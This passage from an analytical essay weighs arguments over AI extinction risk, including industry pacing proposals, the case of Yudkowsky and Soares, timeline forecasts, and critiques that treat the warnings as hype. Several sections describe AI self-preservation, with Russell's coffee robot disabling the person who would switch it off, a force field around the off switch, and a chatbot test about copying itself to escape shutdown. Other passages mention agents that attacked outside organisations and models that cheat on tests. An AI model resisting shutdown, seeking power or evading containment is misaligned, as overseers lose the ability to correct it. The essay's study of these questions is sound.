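Anthropic committed to the evaluators without waiting for anyone else. Under the plan, companies would keep training models but spend more time making each one safe. Amodei believes even "an extra year or two" before models reach critical capabilities could greatly reduce the risk, if researchers use it well.

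According to The Indian Express' *Should frontier AI development slow down?*, Altman promised that OpenAI would accept evaluators too, and said companies need not wait for an exemption from competition law before starting work. Musk and Hassabis also backed a slower pace. Governments were less willing. Alberto recounted in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that President Trump rejected a slowdown on the grounds that "whoever wins AI wins", and that the Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, accused Amodei of trying to preserve American dominance. The White House has since set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents. Amodei welcomed the hotline, but it doesn't slow AI development.

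In November Amodei proposed a law with five elements: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement, and a mechanism for pacing the frontier. The speed limits partly answer Amadori's complaint, since they would restrict what a company builds as well as what it sells. Amodei also wrote that "no one should trust self-regulation by large tech companies as a complete solution". So the most prominent defender of careful building claims that careful companies would be enough if restrained by law and by agreements with one another, but not that a careful company is enough by itself.

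Amodei still calls stopping "infeasible and undesirable". He believes that an authoritarian state might build AI first, that the benefits would be lost or delayed, and that companies can build AI safely. He promises that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that AI could not be built safely. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz finds no explanation of why Amodei thinks Anthropic can build it safely, or of how the company would notice if it could not. This is the weakest part of Amodei's case, because his promise to stop depends on Anthropic's ability to recognise that it has failed.

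### Better us than them

Every developer can say that it would be worse if somebody else built advanced AI first. Altman said it about Google in 2015. Anthropic's founders left OpenAI and started another competitor, believing they would be more careful. Anthropic's *2028 AI leadership* applies the same argument to countries: "Democracies, not authoritarian regimes, must lead in AI development". Each new company may be sincere, and even correct about its rivals, but it still adds a competitor to the race it fears.

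Some invented numbers show when joining helps. Suppose a careless company will build AGI with a 50% risk of disaster, while a careful company would run a 20% risk. If the careful company enters and has an even chance of winning, the overall risk falls to 35%. But the extra competition may make both companies hurry:

| Risk that hurrying adds to each company | Overall risk if the careful company enters |
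| --- | --- |
| 0 points | 35% |
| 10 points | 45% |
| 15 points | 50%, the same as staying out |
| 20 points | 55% |

If rivals copy the careful company's methods, as Amodei hopes, it can speed up the race somewhat more without increasing the overall risk. If the two companies are about equally dangerous, as Yudkowsky and Soares believe, speeding up the race at all increases the risk.

Amodei writes that the Race to the Top works better for a company in the lead, but he admits that "being ahead also accelerates the field". He adds in a footnote that it still works to some extent from behind. Mowshowitz seizes on this, because a company that can improve its rivals from second place has less excuse for trying to come first. Yet *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, in which Mowshowitz lists the policy advocate Nathan Calvin's complaints about Anthropic, includes one about a remark that "you can't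 do safety from second place".

In November 2026 the blogger Scott Alexander argued against a position he named SURA, for "stop unilaterally, raise awareness". Its supporters think companies and employees who take the danger seriously should stop now, whatever others do. Alexander would prefer a global pause, but thinks it probably won't happen. His fallback, "Plan C", is for the careful companies to build as long a lead as they can, stop just before AI becomes really dangerous, use the lead to work on safety, and release their system just before the others catch up.

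In *Contra Scott on SURA* (2026), Vitalik Buterin, who created the cryptocurrency Ethereum, replied that this plan is functionally the same as that of people who openly want to dominate. In both cases the reasoning is that "we are the good guys", so we should accelerate. He objects that the plan works equally well for anyone who believes himself to be good, and that the world goes badly if everyone acts on such beliefs. Some companies may really be more careful than others, as a defender could answer, but under Plan C each company judges its own carefulness, and people outside the company have to live with the consequences.

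Plan C also needs time. Alexander said a really good version had at least a 90% chance of working. In *Scott Alexander's Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused*, Mowshowitz quotes Oliver Habryka's reply that it was "extremely wild" to expect a company to solve alignment with a lead of 6 to 12 months. CA23 expects Anthropic to have less than a month. These figures are all estimates, but the leads are at best the low end of the extra year or two that Amodei himself hopes for. If alignment takes about that long, a company acting alone will not have enough time.

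Amodei denies that the Race to the Top means "rushing to build safe AI faster than others can build unsafe AI". But CA23 thinks, judging by Anthropic's actions, that this is the company's real strategy.

### The argument of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*

Yudkowsky and Soares published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* in 2025, and they mean the title literally.

Yudkowsky and Soares begin with how developers make AI systems, which they compare to growing something rather than designing it. A large language model contains at least billions of numbers. During training, a program adjusts each number slightly to make the model a little more likely to produce the right output, and repeats this an enormous number of times. Engineers write the program that makes the adjustments, but nobody chooses the numbers or understands what most of them do. When a model threatens a user or cheats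 on a test, there is no faulty line of code to find and correct. Researchers can trace some of what happens inside a model, and Amodei wants to use the time gained by pacing partly for this work, called interpretability. Yudkowsky and Soares don't expect it to mature in time.

Next they argue that training does not determine which goals a system will have. Training on hard problems rewards systems that pursue goals persistently, because persistence solves hard problems. But it rewards only behaviour, and many different goals would produce the same good behaviour during training. Their main analogy is evolution, which "trained" humans to pass on their genes. It gave us a taste for sugar, which led our ancestors to useful calories, and a sex drive, which led them to have children. Humans then invented artificial sweeteners, which satisfy the taste with almost no calories, and contraception,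 which lets people have sex without conceiving. Once we had options that our ancestors lacked, satisfying our desires no longer reliably served the ends evolution had selected them for, and a superintelligence would have far more new options than we did.

Most of the disagreement is about this step. Amodei argued in *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026) that the pessimists tacitly assume an AI will be "monomaniacally focused on a single, coherent, narrow goal". He thinks real models are more complicated and pick up a range of humanlike motives from the human writing they learn from. A commenter on *On the Adolescence of Technology*, a discussion of the essay, replied that the supposed assumption is "a carefully argued conclusion", and that a system with complicated goals can still pursue them ruthlessly. Alexander is closer to Amodei and expects models to inherit some virtue by imitating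 people. Mowshowitz objects that this implies a model is virtuous once it has learned to imitate text, until later training corrupts it, and he finds that picture highly misleading.

The evolution analogy also has a weakness, because evolution works without foresight or inspection, whereas a developer can choose the training data, test the model and train it again. Yudkowsky and Soares can answer that testing shows only how a model behaves in tests. This supports the conclusion that nobody can be sure what a trained system wants, but to show that everyone will certainly die, they would also need to show that nearly all the aims training might produce are fatal. They think this is so, because almost any aim is easier to achieve with more energy and materials, and with no humans around who might interfere or build a rival. A system that cared about people even slightly might spare them, since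 doing so would take few of its resources. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that only a narrow range of ways of caring would have this result, and that developers have no reliable way to produce one of them. They may be right, but this is a judgement about minds that nobody has yet observed.

The last step in Yudkowsky and Soares's argument is that developers can learn from their mistakes while AI systems are too weak to kill everyone, but a mistake with a strong enough system may leave nobody alive to learn from it. Developers therefore have to do all their testing on weaker systems, using a method that must still work on the stronger one. Yudkowsky and Soares compare this to launching a space probe. Engineers can test a probe for years on the ground, but they can't reach it for repairs after launch, and they have lost probes to small errors.

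If this is correct, iterative deployment fails exactly when it matters, and the lessons from Amodei's gold mine are about the wrong kind of system. One objection is that progress may be gradual. If the first model able to kill everyone is only slightly stronger than the last one that couldn't, most of what developers learned should still apply. Recursive self-improvement would weaken this objection, because it could make the jump between models much larger. Amodei's proposed speed limits would therefore give developers more time and also make his argument for learning by experience more likely to be true.

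Mowshowitz calls the Yudkowsky-style view "super reasonable" but is not fully convinced, and says he remains very uncertain. His position seems fair, because the argument gives strong reasons to think careful people could fail but weaker reasons to think they must.

Even if a careful company succeeds at alignment, somebody has to decide how much power to give a superintelligence that does what its makers intend. Mowshowitz's *Being Against Handoverism* describes a December 2026 dispute over plans to let AI systems take charge. Leike, who moved from OpenAI to Anthropic, denied that developers silently agree on such a plan. The computer scientist Boaz Barak wants people to stay in control by using aligned AI systems to watch and contain misaligned ones. He thinks this will fail on the current path, and it would need a cap on the rate of progress that he doesn't know how to set. Mowshowitz concludes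 that the companies have no real plan.

### What would decide between them

A long run of good behaviour from stronger and stronger models would favour Amodei somewhat, because it would suggest that training shapes aims better than Yudkowsky and Soares think. It wouldn't settle the matter, because they also expect models to behave well, or well enough, until one is powerful enough to do otherwise. Failures would be stronger evidence. If a company tries hard to remove some form of deception and it returns in the next model, careful work is not keeping up with the models.

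Interpretability could provide better evidence. Suppose researchers could read models' aims from their internal workings and, over several generations of models, correctly predict how they would act in situations unlike any in their training. That would count heavily against the second step of Yudkowsky and Soares's argument, because developers would no longer see only behaviour. If interpretability keeps falling behind as models grow, their case gets stronger.

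The speed of progress is easier to observe. Developers have several chances to find mistakes while they are still survivable if each generation of models is only a little more capable than the last, but they may get only one chance if AI systems start to design their successors with little human help.

Anthropic could also make its position easier to test. It could publish in advance the findings that would convince it that nobody can build superintelligence safely, and let embedded evaluators judge whether it has made those findings. Without that, outsiders have to trust both the company's honesty and its ability to recognize bad news about its own product.

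Some of the disagreement may be more about politics than about AI itself. Mowshowitz wants Amodei to say whether he would favour an indefinite pause that included every relevant country and company. If Amodei would, he wants the same pause as Yudkowsky and Soares and disagrees with them mainly about whether it is achievable. If he would not, he must think that going ahead is worth the risk even when no rival is forcing him to.

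## The case that extinction is unlikely whoever builds AGI

Amodei disagrees with Yudkowsky and Soares about how much it would help if careful people built AGI, but all three think it could kill everyone. Other researchers doubt that it could. Some expect AGI to take decades, or to need methods that nobody has invented. Others think people would keep control of it, or see no reason why a machine would seek power.

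Bengio's *Reasoning through arguments against taking AI safety seriously* answers most of these arguments one by one. He wrote it around 2024, so some of his examples are old, but few of his replies depend on them.

### Language models may be the wrong path

Yann LeCun shared the 2018 Turing Award, computing's highest prize, with Hinton and Bengio, and is the only one of the three who is not deeply worried about AI. He told Forlini (2026), in *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*, that he isn't worried "at all" about AI wiping out humanity. He was Meta's chief AI scientist before he founded AMI Labs, which is working on an alternative to language models, so he stands to gain commercially if language models prove limited.

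Kiến Thức's *“Bố già AI” bác bỏ khả năng AI thông minh* sets out LeCun's calculation. A large language model may learn from about 20 trillion tokens (words or parts of words). At three bytes each, that is 60 terabytes of text. A four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours and, at 2 megabytes a second, has taken in roughly 100 terabytes by sight. LeCun concludes that children learn how the world works by watching it and acting in it, and that more text will not teach a model the same thing.

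The two totals are similar, so the argument depends on the kind of data, not the amount. Even then it isn't decisive, because children born blind also learn how the physical world works, and developers now train models on images and video as well as text. Bengio thinks the question of whether AI has "true" intelligence is a distraction, because the danger depends on what a system can do, not how it does it.

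LeCun argued more broadly in Seoul in October 2026 that current AI only replays knowledge people have already accumulated, except in mathematics and software development (reported in 박, 2026, *얀 르쿤 "AI 인류 지배는 공상과학"…개발 속도조절론에 반박*). He also said that a superhuman system can't suddenly appear and take over, because AI improves gradually in many fields.

His exception is a large one, because AI research consists largely of mathematics and software. A system that is poor at physical tasks might therefore still help to design one that is good at them. Bengio argues that a system could be dangerous without matching every human ability. Matching the best human AI researchers would be enough, since a company could then run hundreds of thousands of copies at once and use them to build a better system.

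The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus has a different objection. He has argued for years that neural networks fail unpredictably in situations unlike those they were trained on, and that making them larger doesn't fix this. Unreliability matters most in long tasks. A system that gets each step right 90% of the time has only a 12% chance of completing 20 steps without an error, but at 99% the chance rises to 82%.

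Reliability is improving quickly, at least on software tasks. METR estimates the length of task that a model completes 80% of the time, measured by how long the task takes a human expert. Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that the record was 1.5 hours on 20 April 2026 and 3 hours 6 minutes on 8 May, when METR added an early version of Anthropic's Mythos. But a system that fails one task in five is still too unreliable to fly a plane. Marcus may be right about how much work remains but wrong that it will take long. Unreliability also isn't very reassuring in a system with access to anything dangerous.

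### 2028 or 2050

The Forecasting Research Institute asked its panel about AGI in April and May 2026, using a demanding definition. To qualify, a system on sale to customers must outperform a professional at the 90th percentile on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in each mainly non-physical occupation. It must do so at no more than five times the cost of human labour.

The median expert gave an 80% chance that, before 2100, most of the panel will agree that such a system exists. If that happens, the median date is 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. Superforecasters, who have strong records on other questions, also gave an 80% chance, with a median date of 2047.

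The 2050 date assumes that AGI arrives this century, and the panel sees a 20% chance that it won't. Including that chance gives roughly a 40% probability of AGI by 2050 and 20% by 2039, though medians from separate questions don't combine exactly. So the panel doesn't expect AGI soon, but its forecasts give little support for ignoring the possibility.

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, expects much faster progress. One of its members, Daniel Kokotajlo, is a former OpenAI researcher who signed the Right to Warn letter. In the group's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), he moved his median date for an "automated coder" from late 2029 to mid-2028. An automated coder is an AI so useful that a leading company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI to write software.

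*Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) includes a simple version of the reasoning. Kokotajlo estimates that AI already doubles the speed of programmers at the leading companies, a gain of 1 over their normal speed of 1. He thinks the gain doubles every five months, and that an automated coder corresponds to a twentyfold speed, or a gain of 19. Going from 1 to 19 takes about 4.2 doublings, or 21 months. Counting from August 2026, the automated coder would arrive around May 2028.

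Estimates of the starting point differ. In an April survey, Anthropic's staff put their own speed-up at about fourfold, while a METR study found a speed-up of 1.04 to 1.2 times. METR thinks its figures are too low, because programmers who expected AI to help were less willing to take part. But the forecast depends much more on the trend continuing than on where it starts, since starting at 1.04 would delay the date only to about spring 2030 if the gain still doubled every five months.

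The 2028 and 2050 forecasts also disagree less than they appear to. An automated coder only has to write software, whereas the institute's AGI has to do nearly every desk job at a reasonable price and convince most of a panel. The AI Futures Project also assumes that progress is as fast as technically feasible and that no government slows it down. Both forecasts could be right if progress is slow after coding is automated.

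Some disagreement remains, however. Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, reported that the vast majority of the same panel's forecasts fell far short of the AI companies' warnings about imminent superintelligence. Since then the panel has moved a little towards the companies. On a ten-point scale of AI's impact by 2040, where 8 is comparable to electricity, the ratings of experts who answered both times rose from 7.86 to 8.06, and those of superforecasters from 7.50 to 7.89.

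Bengio replies to people who think AGI is far off that laws, regulators and treaties can take years or decades to set up. He adds that before ChatGPT, most AI researchers, including him, thought its abilities were decades away. Their mistake is a good reason to start work on the laws, regulators and treaties before experts agree on when AGI will arrive, though it doesn't show that AGI is near.

### A capable system is not yet a powerful one

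In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor accept that AI could matter as much as electricity or the internet, which they also call "normal" technologies. But they reject the picture of AI as an independent superhuman being, and they consider superintelligence, as people usually conceive of it, "incoherent".

Narayanan and Kapoor distinguish between inventing a method, turning it into products, and getting people to adopt the products. Invention can be quick. A model might pass a medical exam on the day of its release, but a hospital still has to find a product that works, train its staff, satisfy regulators and decide who is liable for mistakes. In fields where errors can kill, they expect adoption to lag decades behind capability. They also warn that exam scores are a poor guide to usefulness. In slides from *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan describes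 a "big gap between models and products".

The risk of extinction depends on a system's power, meaning how much it can change in the world, and not just on its capability, meaning how well it does its tasks. People give systems most of their power by connecting them to things. If they do this slowly and watch what happens, a misaligned system will probably go wrong in a minor role before anyone gives it a major one. Narayanan and Kapoor's main remedy for catastrophic risks is resilience, which means making society better able to absorb failures and attacks, whoever causes them.

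The evidence from 2026 is mixed. The difference between Anthropic's survey and METR's study fits the warning that impressive models may help less in practice than users believe. On the other hand, Anthropic's revenue has grown about tenfold a year for several years, according to the AI Futures Project, so customers are buying its products quickly. But that growth doesn't show whether customers would let AI run a power station, which is what matters here.

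The attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents is a harder case for Narayanan and Kapoor, because Hugging Face had not adopted the agents or given them any power. Slow adoption offers less protection from a system that takes control than from one that people hand control to. AI companies can also use a new model to help build the next one without waiting for a hospital or a regulator to accept it. Narayanan and Kapoor could answer that the attack was serious but not catastrophic, and that the purpose of resilience is to survive such attacks.

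Bengio doubts that defenders will always have the advantage. A hostile system would choose whichever attack was hardest to stop, and he considers biological weapons a prime candidate. So the argument from resilience needs evidence about particular kinds of attack, not just a general record of societies coping with new technology.

In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (September 2025), Narayanan and Kapoor say they found it strange that disappointment with OpenAI's GPT-5 had won them supporters. One weak model doesn't confirm their view, and presumably a strong one wouldn't refute it either. They admit that their worldview seems almost tautological to them, as the rival one does to its supporters. *AI is not normal technology*, a reply from 2026, suggests that their essay is popular mainly because people would like it to be true, but even if that is so, it isn't an argument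 against the essay.

### Why a machine might resist being switched off

In a 2019 Scientific American article, *Don't Fear the Terminator*, LeCun and the neuroscientist Tony Zador argued that intelligence doesn't produce a desire to dominate any more than horns do. They said animals evolved a survival instinct because those without one left fewer descendants, whereas AI systems never went through natural selection and will pursue whatever goals people set. They also noted that even among intelligent animals, female elephants cooperate without clear hierarchies and orangutans live mostly alone.

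Stuart Russell replied online that a machine needs no such instinct. *Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun, Russell, Bengio, Zador, and More* reproduces the exchange. Russell imagined a robot whose only reward comes from fetching coffee. A person might switch the robot off before it gets the coffee, and the robot has a button that disables the person.

Suppose the coffee is worth 1 to the robot and the chance of being switched off is *p*. The robot's expected payoff is 1 − *p* if it leaves the person alone and 1 if it presses the button. It therefore presses the button however small *p* is, even if it has no hatred or love of life. Staying switched on is an instrumental goal, meaning one pursued only because it helps achieve another. Yudkowsky and Soares think extra energy and materials would help with almost any aim, so gaining them is an instrumental goal too.

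LeCun answered that designers would have to be "unbelievably stupid" to leave out safeguards, and compared doing so to building a car without brakes. The model can include a safeguard in the form of a penalty *c* for pressing the button. The robot's expected value from pressing is then 1 − *c*, and it leaves the person alone whenever *c* is greater than *p*.

But the penalty only covers actions the designers thought of. Zador, who was defending LeCun, suggested that a sufficiently powerful robot could put an impenetrable force field around its off switch. This would hurt nobody and incur no penalty, but nobody could ever turn the robot off. Russell replied that this was one of the things he was trying to avoid.

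LeCun also pointed out that the robot loses its reason to survive once it has delivered the coffee. That applies only to tasks that end, which excludes making as much money as possible on the stock market, an example another participant had raised. LeCun added that a specialised machine with similar computing power would always defeat a rogue one. Bengio took Russell to be worried that these defensive machines could be misaligned too, and would have weapons.

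LeCun, who worked at Facebook, said the company had stopped maximising clicks several years earlier and had put limits on clickbait, which he argued showed that people can correct a bad objective. Russell replied that Facebook had still put the wrong objective into a system that reached billions of people. Both were right, so the risk depends on whether people will still be able to make corrections when the system is much more capable.

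Bengio thought LeCun and Zador might be satisfied with a 99.9% chance of solving the problem, while Russell was not. A 0.1% chance of losing a little over eight billion people is an expected loss of about eight million lives. A person could agree with LeCun that catastrophe is very unlikely and still want a lot of safety work.

LeCun's recent remarks also weaken his 2019 argument, which relied on engineers to build in safeguards. He told Forlini that the agents in this year's incidents did exactly what people had asked, but that the sandboxes meant to contain them were "leaky and horribly designed". He also said that many AI laboratories lack a fundamental understanding of cybersecurity.

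Tests of self-preservation also need careful interpretation. Quanta Magazine's *Why Do We Tell Ourselves Scary Stories About AI* (2026) examines one in which researchers told a chatbot that nothing mattered except promoting renewable energy. They then showed it an email saying that the company was about to shut it down because of that goal, along with details of how it might copy itself to another server. Hinton concluded that such systems "want to survive like we do". The test is poor evidence of a survival instinct, because the researchers supplied both the motive and the means. It is better evidence for Russell's point, which requires only a goal and a threat to that goal.

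### Thorstad's two objections

David Thorstad, a philosopher at Vanderbilt University, has examined two ideas behind many arguments that AI could cause human extinction. One is that self-improving AI will quickly become vastly more intelligent than people. In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, Thorstad (2024) grants for the sake of argument that AI may approach human intelligence, but disputes that self-improvement would then quickly take it far beyond that level.

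Intelligence would have to grow extraordinarily fast. Even if it doubled every two years, it would take 20 years to increase a thousandfold. In a model by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, it doubles in 7.5 months, has grown a thousandfold by 17.9 months and approaches infinity at 18 months. Thorstad compares this with a 1960 model of world population whose curve had the same shape and predicted an infinite population by 2026.

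He expects growth in AI to slow for several reasons. Good ideas become harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones. In the 1950s a billion dollars of drug research, adjusted for inflation, produced more than 40 approved drugs, but by the 2000s it produced fewer than one. One slow step can also hold up everything else. If nine-tenths of a process becomes instantaneous and the rest can't be sped up, the whole process is only ten times faster. Chips and power stations also take time to build. Performance in chess, Go and weather prediction has improved only steadily, while the computing power behind it grew exponentially.

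These are good reasons to doubt an overnight explosion, but a slower one might still be dangerous. A tenfold increase in speed would fit a decade of AI research into a year. When the AI Futures Project added one of Thorstad's bottlenecks to its model, the time needed to retrain an AI after each improvement, a very fast takeoff became less likely but remained possible. METR's *Forecasting impacts of AI acceleration* (2025) found researchers still divided over whether automating AI research would transform the economy. None of Bengio's arguments requires a system a thousand times more intelligent than a person.

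Thorstad's other target is the move from instrumental goals to catastrophe. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, separates three claims:

- Power would help agents with many different goals to achieve them.
- Many intelligent agents would therefore be likely to seek power.
- They would be likely to seek so much of it that, if they succeeded, they would permanently disempower humanity.

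The first claim doesn't establish the others. Thorstad writes that money would help him with many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the law. Similarly, an AI with several values might be slightly misaligned, say by caring too much about whether people drink green tea, without being willing to sacrifice humanity for that.

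Some researchers have tried to prove mathematically that most agents seek power. The best-known theorem, by Alexander Turner and colleagues, rests on the idea that an agent has more options if it stays on. If shutdown leads to one outcome and staying on leads to three others, an agent whose favourite outcome is random will prefer to stay on in three cases out of four. But developers don't choose goals at random, and preferring to stay on is very different from taking over the world. Thorstad (2024) argues in *What power-seeking theorems do not show* that the leading theorems face five such challenges. Turner, writing as TurnTrout, complains in *Review of Debate on Instrumental Convergence* that LeCun and Russell should have been debating how probable power-seeking is.

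Thorstad also tested an example of Russell's, in which a superintelligence told to cure cancer as fast as possible gives everyone tumours so that it can run trials. When he put this plan to GPT-4o, the model refused and gave sensible moral reasons. This shows that the model can recognise what is wrong with the plan. It is much weaker evidence of what a more capable system would do if it had the chance, because a system could explain why a plan is wrong and still carry it out.

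Bengio's reply is more careful than Russell's example. He imagines an AI with a main goal and a set of safety rules written in ordinary language. Nothing goes wrong while the AI can easily satisfy both, but when they conflict, a strong optimiser will look for readings of the rules that follow their wording but defeat their purpose, as a company's lawyers do with tax law. It would understand morality perfectly well and use that understanding to find the loopholes.

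AI may also be dangerous even if Thorstad's third claim is false. The claim is about a wide range of agents, but one sufficiently powerful agent could be enough, and Bengio notes that a few people might deliberately give an AI the goal of preserving itself. LeCun would reply that other AI systems would stop that AI.

They also disagree about the burden of proof. Thorstad says extraordinary claims need extraordinary evidence and should be considered improbable until they have it. Bengio wants very strong evidence before anyone concludes that there is nothing to worry about. These positions conflict less than they seem to, because Thorstad is discussing what to believe and Bengio is discussing what to do. Bengio cites a 2023 survey in which the median AI researcher gave a 5% chance of extinction-level harm, and says this is far too high to dismiss as a bet on a tiny probability. He admits that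 such guesses can't settle policy by themselves.

### Which premises would fall

The arguments bear on different parts of the five-premise case, and different findings would count against them.

| Argument | Premise it would remove | What would refute it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Language models won't lead to AGI soon (LeCun, Marcus) | 1 | A system based on a language model meets the Forecasting Research Institute's definition within a few years |
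| People will adopt AI slowly and keep control (Narayanan and Kapoor) | 2, and partly 5 | Hospitals or armies quickly give new systems unsupervised control, or a system seizes large resources that nobody gave it |
| Intelligence brings no desire to dominate (LeCun and Zador) | 2, for accidents but not misuse | Systems with no instruction to survive keep resisting shutdown, and further training doesn't stop them |
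| Self-improvement will be slow (Thorstad) | None outright, but it weakens 2 | Several generations of AI each build a much better successor in less time, without extra chips |
| Few systems would sacrifice humanity for power (Thorstad) | 2 | Capable models in realistic tests repeatedly choose mass harm that they understand, because it helps with their task |

None of these arguments refutes premise 4. A company could be thoroughly dishonest even if LeCun is right about everything else, and his complaint about sandboxes is evidence of incompetence at AI companies.

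Some of these findings would come early enough to act on. Researchers can measure how quickly each generation of AI improves the next, and can test for resistance to shutdown while models are still weak. But if they learned that Narayanan and Kapoor were wrong only when a system seized large resources, it might be too late to switch it off.

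## The charge that extinction warnings serve the companies

Some critics accept premise 4, that the public cannot rely on the AI companies, and ask why anyone should then believe a company that says its own product might kill everyone. They suspect that the warnings help the companies by advertising their products, drawing attention away from harms those products already cause, or leading to rules that shut out smaller rivals. A person can believe one of these charges without the others, and different evidence bears on each.

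### Warnings as advertising

Some critics argue that extinction warnings are free advertising, because an AI system that could wipe out humanity could presumably also do useful work for a company. John Thickstun of Cornell University made this argument in July 2026, after OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face. He told the Hindustan Times, in *When AI companies sell models and fear, read between the lines*, that OpenAI was promoting "primarily a public-relations story", part of a campaign that began with its GPT-2 language model in 2019. In his view, when OpenAI says that its technology is dangerous, it implies that the technology is also powerful, worth large investments and entitled to special treatment from regulators. According to Goble's *AI Guardrails Aren't Just About Safety. They're About Who Gets to Decide* (2026), the investor Michael Burry called the warnings of autumn 2026 "hype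 and puffery".

Anthropic did have a commercial interest. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, points out that it was preparing to offer shares to the public and boasting of a potential market of $30 trillion. Karpf is willing to grant that Amodei's concern is genuine, but thinks that concern is a reason to trust him with less power.

*Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence* (Belsunces Gonçalves, 2025) makes an academic version of this charge. It argues that AGI is sustained by "deep hype", the promise to transform civilisation at some undefined date. Ordinary hype promises results soon, so it ends in a product or in disappointment, but deep hype is almost impossible to check, so investors can go on believing it. Because AGI is vaguely defined, people who disagree about what it is can each fund the version they like best. Talk of existential risk also helps sustain the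 hype by making an extreme financial gamble look like an ethical duty.

This is a theory built from industry leaders' statements, and Belsunces Gonçalves does not test whether warnings bring in money. A forecast that nobody can check yet may still be true. Some recent warnings have dates, such as Coxon's for the end of 2027, so they could soon be proved wrong.

If warnings of extinction helped sell AI, other companies selling it should have copied them, but for years most didn't. In 2018 Jeff Bezos of Amazon called the idea of an AI overlord overhyped, and the chief executive of Nvidia, which profits from almost every AI company, disliked talk of armageddon. Sam Altman of OpenAI wrote in early 2015 that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence. By late 2023 he was saying he didn't think we would all go extinct, and his 2024 essay *The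 Intelligence Age* did not mention extinction. If the warnings were advertising, he had little reason to play them down while raising billions of dollars. But the change also suggests that something other than the danger determines what he emphasizes, unless he had good reason to think the danger had shrunk.

Hindustan Times' *Making AI safer is not impossible* argues that the warnings have grown louder because the risk has grown. AI systems from several companies have attacked outside organisations, and Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body that sells no models, accidentally launched an attack while testing one. Thickstun may be right about how OpenAI presented its own accident, but OpenAI's publicity does not explain the institute's accident.

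### Distraction from present harms

Truthdig's *Discipline and Punish* (2026) argued that the apocalypse story misdirects both AI's opponents and its regulators, and urged readers not to fall for it. Gebru and other critics make a similar argument. The complaint is about both the motive behind extinction warnings, which is hard to test, and their effect, which is easier to test.

Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi, political scientists at the University of Zurich, tested the effect in *Existential Risk Narratives about AI Do Not Distract from Its Immediate Harms*, published in the journal PNAS in 2025. They ran three preregistered online survey experiments (they recorded their plans before collecting the data) with 10,800 participants in the United States and Britain. Participants read headlines that presented AI as a catastrophic risk, described its immediate effects on society, or emphasised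 its benefits. The catastrophic headlines made people more worried about catastrophe but no less worried about immediate harms. People were already much more worried about immediate harms than about catastrophe.

That is good evidence against the simplest version of the charge, in which people can worry only so much, so worrying about extinction makes them worry less about other harms. It is weaker evidence about the effect of years of coverage, because participants read only a few headlines in a survey. Hoes and Gilardi also did not study editors or legislators, who can take up fewer issues at once than the public can. A parliament may have time for only one AI bill this year, even if people worry about both bias and extinction.

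The charge that extinction warnings distract from other harms is more plausible when applied to legislation. Ramzanali and Lenhart (2026), in *Regulating AI Well Requires Paying Down Our Regulatory Debt*, accept that laws for a few frontier developers may be necessary, but object that such laws would leave out corporate surveillance, the sale of personal data and market concentration. Laws could have these gaps even if the warnings are sincere, and the remedy is to broaden the laws rather than to stop warning about extinction.

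### Rules that shut out rivals

Regulatory capture occurs when an industry or its largest firms shape rules for their own benefit. It often works through fixed costs. Suppose every developer has to spend $20 million a year on audits. That is 0.1% of revenue for a company with $20 billion in sales, but twice the revenue of a start-up with $10 million. The large company might welcome the expense if it drove the start-up out of business. E.J. Antoni makes this argument in Townhall's *What’s Really Behind the Call to Regulate AI* (2026), while conceding that the executives' fears may be sincere. In *Behind the AI ‘Extinction’ Power Bid*, published in Byline Times, Ahmed (2026) similarly accuses the companies of using "unproven extinction warnings" to justify restricting smaller rivals while they seek more influence over the rules.

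Aidan Gomez runs Cohere, a smaller AI company in Toronto. On 13 September 2026, the day after Amodei called for a slowdown, Cohere published his *Who Gets to Define the Rules for AI?*, which called the leading companies "a cartel by any other name". His best precedent is the bond-rating industry. In 1975 the US Securities and Exchange Commission designated three firms as official raters, and it never published criteria for how another firm could qualify. Bond issuers paid for the ratings. Twenty-five years later there were still only three official raters, and they went on to give top ratings to the mortgage securities behind the 2008 financial crisis.

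Amodei's embedded evaluators may have the same conflict of interest as the bond raters. The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei's AI Cartel* reports that Anthropic is paying the consultancy Accenture $1 billion over five years to evaluate it. If so, Accenture has a reason to be lenient, because the company it evaluates is paying it. A public body could choose and pay the evaluators instead.

But Gomez does not think the danger is invented. He wrote that he does not "downplay the risks". His disagreement is over who should write the rules, and two days later he told an investment summit that the solutions should come from the public and governments, in consultation with industry (Karadeglia and Lord, 2026, *Silicon Valley shouldn’t self-regulate on AI safety, Cohere CEO says*).

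Gomez also has a commercial interest in the dispute, so if such an interest discredits Amodei's warning, it discredits Gomez's reply too. Cohere sells AI to governments and businesses that don't want to depend on American suppliers, and in September it agreed to a merger valuing the combined company at roughly $20 billion, according to Observer's *Inside Cohere’s $20 Billion Sovereignty Bet, With Co-Founder Nick Frosst* (2026). When the US Commerce Department made Anthropic temporarily withdraw its newest models in June, Cohere received a "huge number of inbounds" from companies and governments.

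David Sacks, who co-chairs President Trump's science and technology council, argued in September that AI companies need no permission to slow down (covered in Bolt (2026), *David Sacks Just Called Big AI’s Bluff*). That is true of any one company, but a company that slows down alone falls behind, and a joint slowdown may break competition law. A company might want to bind its rivals out of fear of a race or out of greed, so that wish is not evidence of which motive it has.

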